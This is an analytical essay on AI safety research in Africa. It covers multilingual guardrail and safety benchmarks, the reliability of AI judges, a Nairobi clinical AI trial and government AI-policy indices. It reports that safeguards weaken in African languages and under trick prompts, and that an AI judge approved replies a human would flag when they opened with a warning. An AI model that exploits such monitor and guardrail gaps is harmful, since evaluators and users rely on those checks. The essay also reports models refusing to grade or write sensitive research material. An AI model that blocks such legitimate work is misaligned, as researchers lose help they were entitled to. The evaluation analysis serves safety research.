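The easiest task was recognising which prompts were harmful. Many AI services do this with a guardrail model, a separate model that screens what users type. Azime and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when a model misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less in African languages. About half the prompts are harmless, so random guessing would score about 50%.

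Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guardrails more often flagged harmless ones. A company relying on one of these guardrails in Hausa could let dangerous requests through or turn away ordinary customers. General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of either kind, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15% lower in African languages than in English.

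Models did much worse when they had to sort prompts into the ten categories of harm, scoring below 60%. The strongest African-adapted model, Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, scored 58% in English and 55% in African languages, so language was not its main obstacle. Models had the most trouble with the categories for systemic and ethical risk. Azime and colleagues connect this to the concerns in African white papers. But those categories are also vague, and annotators had to choose just one for prompts that could fit several.

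The most useful results are ratings of models' replies. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 2,500 replies from each for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The scores below are average ratings out of 100, so they do not show how many replies were dangerous.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
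| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

The gap has probably narrowed a lot since 2023 for people who use the best commercial models, and it may now be smaller still because OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests. The gap remains large for open models, so a clinic that runs one on site because of a poor internet connection would get much weaker safeguards.

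The 2.1-point gap for GPT-5.6 Luna may also be too favourable. It is an average over ten languages, so it could hide a serious problem in one of them. AfriGuard's main comparison also uses plain harmful and harmless requests. In the joint test, safeguards were weakest when users tried to trick the model, so the gap could be wider in those cases.

### Incoherent replies

A model can also fail to help with a harmful request because its command of the language is too poor to give a useful answer. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it often in African-language replies. A tester who counted only harmful answers would mistake these failures for safe behaviour.

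Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests in Wolof. It refuses 40, writes nonsense in reply to 50 and gives harmful help with 10, so its harmful-answer rate is 10%. If the next version writes good Wolof but has no better safety training, some of the 50 nonsense replies could become harmful ones, raising the rate to as much as 60%. Improving a model's command of a language could therefore make it more dangerous, even though the earlier test seemed reassuring.

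Separate scores for safety and language quality make this easier to spot. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, uses Google's Gemini to grade replies for safety, helpfulness and quality. The safety grade alone would be misleading, because harmless information counts as safe even if it has little to do with the question. The quality grade covers coherence, tone and needless switching into English. In the joint test, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for some replies that did not fit their original grades.

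### AI judges and human graders

AI judges save money, but they can miss the replies a safety test is meant to find. In the joint test, the AI judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six languages, which did not include Kiswahili. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%.

Despite that result, the judge could be missing most of the unacceptable replies in Kiswahili, as happened with one model in Japanese. Japan's team published a breakdown of 400 of that model's replies. The human graders found 30 of them unacceptable, but the judge approved 19 of those 30, or 63%. Because these were the only disagreements about whether a reply was acceptable, the overall disagreement rate was just 4.75%.

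Disagreements most often arose when a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, because the judge often took the warning at face value. Japan's team also noted that human graders could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Human graders are inconsistent too. South Korea's team found significant disagreements among four reviewers, and a reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. Most languages in the exercise had only a few reviewers, so one strict or lenient reviewer could noticeably change the results.

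AfriGuard's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Azime and colleagues chose Sol after finding that other models blocked some of the material they were supposed to grade. Vij and colleagues, by contrast, avoided judges from the same family as the models they tested. Any bias towards Luna could exaggerate its lead over Gemini. Such bias would have less effect on the comparison between Luna's English and African-language scores, but a judge that reads Wolof poorly could distort that comparison too by missing harmful details. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the judge's ratings, but did not analyse in detail how closely the different methods agreed.

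### Translated prompts

Several translated prompts in the joint exercise were poorly suited to their new audiences. One concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese replies, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired under Canadian law, so the request was not harmful there. Other prompts kept Japanese names and media figures in every language. A Kiswahili speaker in Mombasa is unlikely to ask about a private citizen of Yokohama, and a model's reply to such a question is weak evidence of how it would answer one about a neighbour.

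Grok 3 generated AfriGuard's scenarios, which are set in African countries, and native speakers from those countries checked whether they were plausible and culturally accurate. Azime and colleagues chose Grok partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects or lacked recent knowledge of the countries. The reviewers could reject a bad scenario, but in that task they could not add a local danger that Grok had missed. For a more independent test, researchers could first collect scenarios from local police, nurses or election monitors and use a model only to produce variations.

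### How much of the language gap is African

Most of the evidence suggests a problem with neglected languages in general, not just African ones. In the joint test, models gave nonsense replies in Telugu and Farsi as well as Kiswahili. Safety also failed to carry over from English to Japanese and Korean, so that problem extends beyond neglected languages.

The experiments in AfriGuard suggest that missing training data is a large part of the cause. When Azime and colleagues further trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their prompts and model answers, its score for recognising harmful prompts in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. They also trained a filter with only 270 million parameters that was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. Some of this improvement may come from learning the style of the prompts, because the same process produced both the training and the test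 sets. Still, if better data can fix much of the problem, the same remedy would probably work for languages outside Africa, such as Quechua.

AfriGuard also can't separate the effect of an African setting from that of an African language, because its English prompts describe African situations too. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model, scored 98.8 on the English prompts, which suggests that the settings alone caused it little difficulty. To measure the effect of setting properly, researchers would need to compare matched scenarios from Africa and elsewhere, all in English.

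The number of languages is more particular to Africa. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts 58 African languages by whether they have the resources for a safety benchmark. It classes 15 as fully ready, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging, and the rest of the continent's languages as needing basic support first. Africa has around 2,000 languages, so most have no realistic prospect of a proper safety test soon. Azime and colleagues chose the ten languages in AfriGuard partly for their online text and available annotators, so these are among the easier cases, and the gap is probably wider in many of the others.

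### The United Nations panel

In its preliminary report in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) similarly finds that AI systems still struggle to perform well across languages and cultures. It adds that computing power, testing expertise and data are concentrated where companies build AI, so most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or fully adapt. But it also finds that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so that shortage is not specific to Africa.

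Orembo cites the panel's example of a mistranslated medical term, but the example does not show how often such errors occur or whether current models still make them. The panel's summary also gives a positive example from health care, in which frontline workers in low-resource settings use AI tools adapted to local languages to provide better care.

In November, the panel gave governments more specific advice. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel recommended testing models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services, and found them considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. In the joint test, French replies were acceptable about as often as English ones, with an average gap of around 1%. A ministry in Senegal, for example, could therefore test a model only in French and get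 a good result that did not hold for people who use it in Wolof.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

The best evidence about how AI affects patients comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. A green light means the tool has found no problem, and a yellow light means it has advice the officer can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can still ignore the advice.

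*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of its officers to receive the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

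| Type of error | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

Doctors found these faults in the written record, and many would not have harmed the patient. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

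OpenAI supplied the model for the study, paid for the research, chose the doctors who rated the visits and helped with the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. OpenAI presents the partnership as a way to close the gap between what its models can do and how people use them, which is also in its commercial interest. The random assignment of officers and the blind ratings make the result more credible than those ties alone would suggest. The study also shows another weakness of AI judges. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings.

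Putting the tool into daily use revealed problems that testing the model alone would have missed. Responses slowed down when many officers used it at once, so Penda rewrote part of the software. Early versions asked for tests that the clinics didn't offer. In the first month, officers with the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as officers without it finished visits that the tool would have flagged. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The reductions in error therefore reflect the whole programme, including management, rather than GPT-4o alone.

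Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. But iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study, and that both deaths might have been prevented if staff had followed the tool's alerts.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the same tool in a stricter trial from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and looked for treatment failure, including death and unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health charity PATH sponsored it, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Three of Penda's authors on the first study also worked on this one.

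Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The plausible range for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

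Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when an officer had used the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

The trial also tested the assumption that a human will catch an AI system's mistakes and use its good advice. Experts rated 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, and in 71.6% of cases the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. These results are a reason to be wary of treating the officer as a reliable safeguard.

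Reviewers linked none of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the tool. With no such harm among 4,693 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.064%. That rate would mean 3,200 seriously harmed patients a year across the 5 million consultations in the earlier example of 1,000 clinics, which is above the threshold for a severe risk. The first study had 20,589 visits in its AI group, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.015%. But it relied on Penda's safety reports, and only 38.5% of patients answered the follow-up call, so it could have missed harm at home.

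A larger trial would be difficult. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, told NPR that researchers would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. If the Gates Foundation and OpenAI randomly chose which of their 1,000 planned clinics received AI tools first, the rollout could serve as a trial that large.

The results also may not apply to the rural clinics in that rollout. Penda's clinics are private and urban, with cloud-based records and regular audits of staff. Officers entered the information and patients never used the tool, so the trial does not show how well a model would talk to patients in Swahili. The language tests do not measure what happens to people who act on a model's reply. A study that combined a clinical trial with language tests would come much closer to measuring the portability gap that Ireri and colleagues describe.

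The clinic studies come closest to passing the fourth test. They measured how an AI tool affected care in African clinics, and found that it could improve medical records without clearly improving patients' health. But the health result was unclear mainly because treatment failures are rare in primary care, which would be true in many countries. To learn how African conditions affect the results, researchers would need to run the same trial in clinics with different staffing, equipment or power supplies.

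## How government attention to AI safety has been measured

Researchers have measured how African governments respond to AI, and these results could count towards the test on findings. The most quoted result is that only 26.8% of African countries showed any activity on AI safety. Another is that African leaders say far more about how AI could help their economies than about what could go wrong. Both results are probably broadly right, but they are weak evidence that this neglect of safety is specific to Africa.

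### The 26.8% figure

The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published in 2024. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, describe how it worked. One researcher in each of 138 countries, 41 of them African, answered 98 questions on each of 19 areas of responsible AI, and other staff reviewed the answers. In each area, including "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence:

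- Government frameworks, which are national laws, regulations, policies, strategies or guidelines.
- Government actions, which are steps to write or carry out a framework, and other projects that a government leads.
- The work of non-state actors, meaning universities, civil society groups and companies.

Segun and colleagues report that 11 of the 41 African countries (26.8%) had at least one of the three kinds of evidence on safety, and only Kenya had all three.

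In the abstract of their white paper, Segun and colleagues describe the 26.8% as the share of "states" that showed concrete activity. But a country could count because of one university project, even if its government had done nothing, so the share of African governments that were active may have been lower. The index also left out 13 of Africa's 54 countries. The share for the whole continent would be between 20%, if none of those 13 had any activity, and 44%, if all of them did.

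A country did not have to do much to be counted. Kenya's framework was a passage in its Digital Masterplan that called for a future national AI plan to make systems safe and secure. For Ghana, Segun and colleagues cite a policy framework that the government was still developing. Thirty countries did not meet even this standard, and the 11 that did were not necessarily testing any AI systems.

The index's safety area mostly covers whether systems are technically sound, which is much narrower than the white paper's definition of AI safety. Segun and colleagues also describe data protection and cybersecurity laws as foundations for AI safety. They count 36 of Africa's 54 countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. If those laws counted as safety activity, about 70% of African countries would have some.

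The white paper's main statistic on government activity was also 21 months out of date when the paper appeared in August 2025. Data collection for the index ended on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the index missed everything governments did in response to the summit. It also missed South Africa's draft national AI policy framework, which came out in 2024 and has a section on safety and security.

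### Africa and the rest of the world

A low figure for Africa is evidence of African neglect only if other regions did better. Adams and colleagues report that 38 of the 138 countries (28%) had taken steps on AI safety, which makes Africa's 26.8% look about average. But the 28% leaves out some countries that had a framework but had taken no other steps. Adams and colleagues also report that 36% of countries had a government framework, a government action or both.

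This combined figure allows a fairer comparison. It covers 49 or 50 countries, at most 11 of them African, so at least 38 of the 97 countries outside Africa, or 39%, had some government activity on safety. Africa's share was at most 27%, even with universities and companies included. African governments were less active than governments elsewhere, but the researchers found no government activity on safety in nearly two-thirds of all countries.

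Segun and colleagues also point out that Africa had the lowest average safety score of any region. This is weaker evidence than the count of countries, because the scores depend partly on how well a country is governed in general. Adams and colleagues adjusted them using World Bank and Freedom House ratings of factors such as corruption, the rule of law and freedom of expression. If two countries had identical safety policies that earned 60 points, but adjustment factors of 0.9 and 0.3, their final scores would be 54 and 18. The adjustment is reasonable for an index meant to reflect whether policies are likely to work, but it means a low score can reflect weak courts as well as a lack of interest in AI.

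Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy (2025), in *Strengthening AI governance*, calculated regional averages for the whole index, covering all 19 areas:

| Region | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| North America | 48.7 |
| Europe | 38.9 |
| Middle East | 22.9 |
| Asia and Oceania | 19.8 |
| South and Central America | 17.5 |
| Caribbean | 6.0 |
| Africa | 5.8 |

The adjustment can explain only part of Africa's gap with Europe. Kumar and colleagues say that every country kept at least a quarter of its original score, so Africa's average before adjustment was at most about 23, still well below Europe's. But the adjustment could account for much of the gap with Asia or Latin America. Africa and the Caribbean score practically the same, especially given that Kumar and colleagues filled in missing data with zeros or subregional averages. Whatever keeps these scores low is therefore not unique to Africa.

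### The 2026 edition

The second edition came out in July 2026 and covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises the results. Africa again has the lowest regional average, at 22 out of 100, 13 points below the world average. The only African countries above the world average are Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

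The scores of 5.8 and 22 are not comparable, because the new edition uses different indicators and groups them into five dimensions instead of three. The rise therefore doesn't show how much African governance improved. The center describes AI safety and security as one of the fastest-growing areas of governance worldwide, but its summary doesn't give the number of African countries active on safety. The 26.8% figure thus has no direct update, and papers that still quote it are describing the situation in 2023.

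The researchers' new figures include 170 cases in which an African country had a framework covering one of the index's topics, or about 4.4 topics per country, compared with an average of 4.7 across the Global South. In Africa, 21% of these cases are legally enforceable, compared with 22% across the Global South. The Global South figures include African countries, which makes the two sets more alike than they would otherwise be. Even so, African governments' reliance on strategies and guidelines instead of binding law looks typical of poorer countries.

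The average number of topics covered by frameworks in the Global South rose by 88% between the two editions, compared with 35% in the Global North. But the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4 because the North started from a much higher level.

Nigeria's result shows that the overall score is a weak measure of safety. The country rose 42 places to 38th in the world with a score of 45.93, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026). Nigeria has no AI safety institute, yet it scored slightly higher than Singapore, which has one and scored 45.21. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* explains that Nigeria earned praise in the index mainly for teaching people about AI and protecting children's data. Its data protection law, for example, requires a parent or guardian to consent before anyone processes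 a child's personal data. These protections are useful, but a regulator could not use them to find out whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a government behaves well either. The researchers documented AI uses they consider an unacceptable risk in Kenya and Ghana, which rank third and fourth in Africa, and in Uganda.

Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* announces an Africa AI Governance Index for 2026, to which 97 fellows contributed research across all 54 African states. The index avoids the problem of missing countries, but because it covers only Africa, it cannot show whether African governments do less than governments elsewhere.

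### Speeches and strategies

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan studied what governments say about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued from 2023 to 2026. They also read the African Union's AI strategy and the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries. The paper's introduction gives the number of countries as 12, but its methods section and table list 13.

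They rated each strategy on four dimensions: its tone (enthusiastic, cautious, or instrumental, meaning that it treats AI as a tool that needs managing), how strongly it presents AI as a route to development, how prominent safety and risk are, and how much detail it gives on carrying out its plans. They also sorted the speakers into three groups. "Development Champions" talk mostly about growth, "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine the two.

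Every strategy scored high on development. The safety ratings varied much more, as the nine countries with ratings for both strategies and speeches show:

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
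| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

The strategies of Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania also rated low, as did Uganda's speeches. The African Union rated medium-high on both.

Morocco is the clearest example of an African government that pays attention to risk. It was the only country whose speeches emphasized safety more than development. Nigeria's strategy received its high rating partly because it includes a formal framework for assessing risks.

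Ethiopia has the largest gap between strategy and speeches. Its strategy discusses safety at some length, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that the country's "slumber" worries him more than AI does. One possible reason is that officials write strategies to cover every subject, while leaders speak at launches and investment events where they want to sound optimistic. Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments often promise more in strategies than they can deliver, and that what a leader says depends on the occasion and the audience.

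The gap could also be due to chance, because the sample is small. It has 35 items from 11 sources, an average of about three each, so a single speech could change a country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language and translation difficulties, which could matter for countries where leaders speak mostly in French, Arabic or Amharic.

### Whether the ratings show neglect

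Of the 13 national strategies, six rated low on safety and seven rated medium or higher. Of the ten governments whose speeches were studied, four rated low and six medium or higher. These numbers support the claim that governments emphasise development more than safety, but not the general claim that they neglect safety, since about half give it at least moderate attention.

More specifically, Iluobe and Selvan claim that governments overlook structural safety. They use "proximate safety" for near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased software and cybercrime. "Structural safety" covers longer-term dangers that no country can handle alone, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced AI that pursues goals harmful to people. They say neither kind is more important than the other.

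This claim cannot be tested with their tables, because they give each country a single safety rating that doesn't separate proximate from structural risks. A strategy could rate high by covering privacy and bias thoroughly without mentioning the concentration of power. The evidence for neglect of structural risks is their description of the documents, and they do not count how often each subject comes up.

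The boundary between the categories is also unclear. Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of technology platforms as governance challenges. Platform power should be a structural concern by their own definition, yet they use Kenya as an example of attention to proximate risks. They also say that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI. These examples are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that existing policies seemingly give structural risks "no attention at all".

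These categories are so open to interpretation that it matters who assigned the ratings. Iluobe and Selvan say they read each document in full and rated it against set criteria, but they do not say whether both of them rated every document or how often they agreed. The usual safeguard is for two people to rate the documents separately and report how much more often they agree than they would by chance. If two raters each called about half of the 13 strategies low, they would agree on six or seven by guessing, so agreement on ten would be only three or four more than expected by chance.

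The study's 35 documents were too few and too varied for software to sort well by topic, so not using it was reasonable. But a second person can more easily check every rating in a small collection. Publishing the passages behind each rating would also let readers judge for themselves.

A later event slightly weakens the claim about structural safety. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed in September that the BRICS countries set up an international body to evaluate AI. Iluobe and Selvan say structural risks require international coordination. However, one proposal does not change the general pattern, and they had already classed South Africa as a Governance Advocate.

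Iluobe and Selvan also rely on earlier African papers without checking them closely enough. They repeat Segun and colleagues' claim about AI in Kenya's 2022 election, but the BBC article cited for that claim does not support it. They also write that Ireri and colleagues "show" that safety tests from elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, but that paper argued this was likely and did not measure it. In these cases, researchers are building on one another's work, as the test for a community requires, but are not yet correcting its errors.

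### Why governments might put safety second

Iluobe and Selvan discuss several reasons why governments might give little attention to AI safety. One is that safety is a luxury good, which countries care about only once they have met basic needs. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu goes further and argues that Africa should not be discussing AI while many people lack electricity. A more moderate version is that governments are setting sensible priorities. For example, a health minister who is short of nurses may reasonably spend nothing on a risk that seems uncertain or distant.

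Iluobe and Selvan reply that the most important risks for African countries are already present: disinformation, misuse of surveillance, job losses and growing dependence on foreign technology. They also argue that the choice between innovation and safety is largely a false one, because badly governed AI is unlikely to benefit most people.

The reply that AI already causes harm works better for proximate risks, such as disinformation and surveillance, than for structural ones. By Iluobe and Selvan's own account, governments already discuss proximate risks most, and pointing to those risks does not show that a minister should spend time on misaligned AI. Malaria and power cuts also cause harm now, so Iluobe and Selvan would need to show that money spent on AI safety prevents more harm than the same money spent on clinics. Their best argument on structural risks is about lock-in. Contracts,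 infrastructure and technical standards are hard to reverse, so a government that waits until it is richer may have fewer choices.

The luxury explanation predicts that richer countries will pay more attention to AI safety. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern worldwide, with average index scores of 64 in developed countries and 3 in the poorest group, although the adjustment for quality of government exaggerates the difference. Within Africa, the safety ratings of countries' strategies don't follow income closely. Rwanda and Ethiopia, among the poorer countries in the sample, rated higher than South Africa and Egypt, among the richer ones. But a government can write a strategy without spending much, so spending on regulators or testing would be a better check.

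Another explanation is that technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal and colleagues on large technology companies' growing power in policymaking, and conclude that outside influence is partly responsible for pushing safety aside. This is plausible, since foreign companies supply much of the infrastructure African governments want. But Iluobe and Selvan give no example of an African government that dropped or weakened a safety measure because of a company. Records of meetings or successive drafts of a strategy could provide one.

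Regulatory habit better explains which kinds of risk governments choose to address. Privacy violations and cybercrime fit existing laws and agencies. They have identifiable victims, and a politician who appears in a deepfake has a personal reason to act. The concentration of power in foreign companies has no obvious victim to complain and no obvious agency to deal with it. Iluobe and Selvan accept that this partly explains the pattern but say it does not excuse inaction.

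A simpler reason, according to Adams and colleagues, is that governments can be expected to give AI governance a low priority in countries where few people use AI. This fits the low rates of use across much of Africa and suggests that government attention will rise as more people use AI.

None of these explanations is specific to Africa. Scarce money, company lobbying, old agencies and low use of AI would affect governments in Bolivia or Nepal in much the same way. Iluobe and Selvan do not compare Africa with any other region. To find out whether African governments are unusual, researchers could match the 13 African strategies with 13 from countries elsewhere that have similar incomes and levels of AI use. Raters who could not see the countries' names could then count the passages on each kind of risk.

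### Government activity and research

Government attention, even if measured perfectly, would be weak evidence about whether African AI safety research is a field. Segun and colleagues write that diaspora experts, universities and civil society groups do much of the work on AI safety, so a country can have active researchers even when its government does little.

The first edition of the index also covered non-state actors, and Adams and colleagues name 13 African countries whose universities were working on responsible AI. But non-state actors made up only 20% of a country's overall score, so a country whose universities did outstanding work in all 19 areas but whose government did nothing could score at most 20 out of 100. The count behind the 26.8% figure is also a poor measure of research, because a country with one small project counts the same as a country with a large laboratory.

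Counting by country also works badly for research that crosses borders. AfriGuard's two lead authors work in Germany, while native speakers of ten African languages checked its prompts. A survey of activity inside each African country could easily miss the project or record only part of it.

The 26.8% figure also predates nearly all the African safety papers, because data collection for the first edition ended in November 2023. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produced the figure, has since published safety research itself. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists more than 45 publications on AI governance over the year, including the white paper by Segun and colleagues.

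Government neglect could encourage research if it leads foundations and foreign agencies to fund work that governments will not. It could also hold research back by leaving researchers without public data, secure jobs or officials who use their results. Finding out which is happening would require counting the researchers, their papers and their funding sources directly.

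## Who produces the research and who leads it

Two networks produce most of the African work on AI safety. One grew out of work on responsible AI and centres on the Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town. The other grew out of concern about global catastrophes and centres on the ILINA Program, whose seminar meets in Nairobi and online. Since 2025 they have shared a base at the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town (UCT). The fifth test depends partly on whether these groups can outlast their grants, and the sixth partly on whether they check one another's work.

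### From Research ICT Africa to the Global Center

The Global Center grew out of Research ICT Africa, the older think tank where Orembo works. APRI's *Rachel Adams*, an earlier profile, describes Adams as running the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI at Research ICT Africa. AI4D Africa's *Introducing the Global Center on AI Governance* announced the center in June 2024. Adams became its head, and the observatory and the index are now its flagship projects. The center's own *Launch of a new center on equitable AI governance* calls it Africa's first think tank dedicated to AI governance.

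The Global Center on AI Governance has a team of 13 and teaches certificate courses with three South African universities. It planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and received more than 1,000 registrations. By its own count, 97 independent sources cited its work in 2025/26, and more than 30 publications cited the index. The center added safety to its programme only recently. A more typical project is its survey of 3,095 South Africans, run with the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African research body. About two-thirds of respondents had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means.

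Research ICT Africa is still active but seldom uses the word "safety", filing its work under "Just AI" instead. Its *AI governance* lists two policy briefs from August 2026, one on AI surveillance and the other on how government purchasing shuts small African firms out of AI markets. *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes three-month posts for four researchers who hold or are studying for doctorates at southern African universities. A search for only "AI safety" would miss most of this output, although surveillance is one of the first risks in Segun and colleagues' white paper.

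### The Hub

The Hub opened on September 28, 2025, with a three-year plan for research, training and policy work (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Adams co-leads it with Jonathan Shock of UCT.

Its targets are modest. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* promises at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. The initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 students at honours level (the year after a first degree in South Africa), four at master's level and one at doctoral level. The university could keep teaching the planned honours courses after the grant ends, which would help with the fifth test. But a research field needs people who stay to do research, and one doctoral place will train few of them.

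The Hub also hasn't settled what it means by safety. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety as technical work to make systems reliable and prevent harm, and security as defending AI systems against deliberate attack. Yet a major stream of the Hub's current research uses discussion circles with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls, and some of those harms may fit neither definition. For example, someone who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague may be using a reliable system that nobody has attacked. The harm is serious, but studying it takes ethnography and law more than engineering.

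The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* adds tools for detecting disinformation in African languages and methods for red-teaming African-trained models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. It also describes the African Compute Initiative, which would give researchers more processors for AI work. Sharing these processors could be the Hub's most lasting contribution, since researchers could keep using them after 2028.

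### The ILINA Program

ILINA began around 2022 with broader interests than AI. In its call for applicants, the ILINA Program (2024) offered African students and recent graduates a 12-week seminar on animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, especially from AI and biotechnology. Fellows then spent three months on a research project and received $3,500.

The programme has since come to focus mainly on AI, and its research questions now relate more closely to Africa. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included the question of how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. The first item on its list referred applicants to a collection of ideas on the website of Markus Anderljung, a researcher at Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI.

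A year later, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* named seven areas of its own. Three concern Africa or the Global South directly: African policymaking, the effect of EU law on poorer countries, and models of how frontier AI could cause harm there. The other four are whistleblowers, tests for misuse, AI agents and legal doctrine, which researchers anywhere could study. ILINA therefore now has more control over its research questions, but it still shares many of them with the wider AI safety and governance field.

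Five of the Ireri paper's nine authors list ILINA as an affiliation, and four of those five also list the Hub. Much of the Hub's visible work on severe risk is therefore also ILINA's, so counting the two separately would make the community look bigger than it is.

### Other researchers

The Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) works on how poorer countries can get access to advanced AI without weakening security. Sumaya Nur Adan, one of the white paper's authors, is behind it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes Adan as an Oxford research affiliate who has also advised the British government on AI risk. CASA says it focuses on the "Global Majority", the countries where most of the world's people live, so Africa is only part of its subject. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, hosts CASA.

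Chinasa Okolo, who founded the research organisation Technēcultură and works on AI policy at the United Nations, co-wrote the Ireri paper and gave the keynote at the Hub's launch. Four of the white paper's authors were from the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Ghana, and three were from the HSRC. The white paper therefore drew on more institutions than the Global Center alone, but none of these seven co-wrote the later safety papers discussed here.

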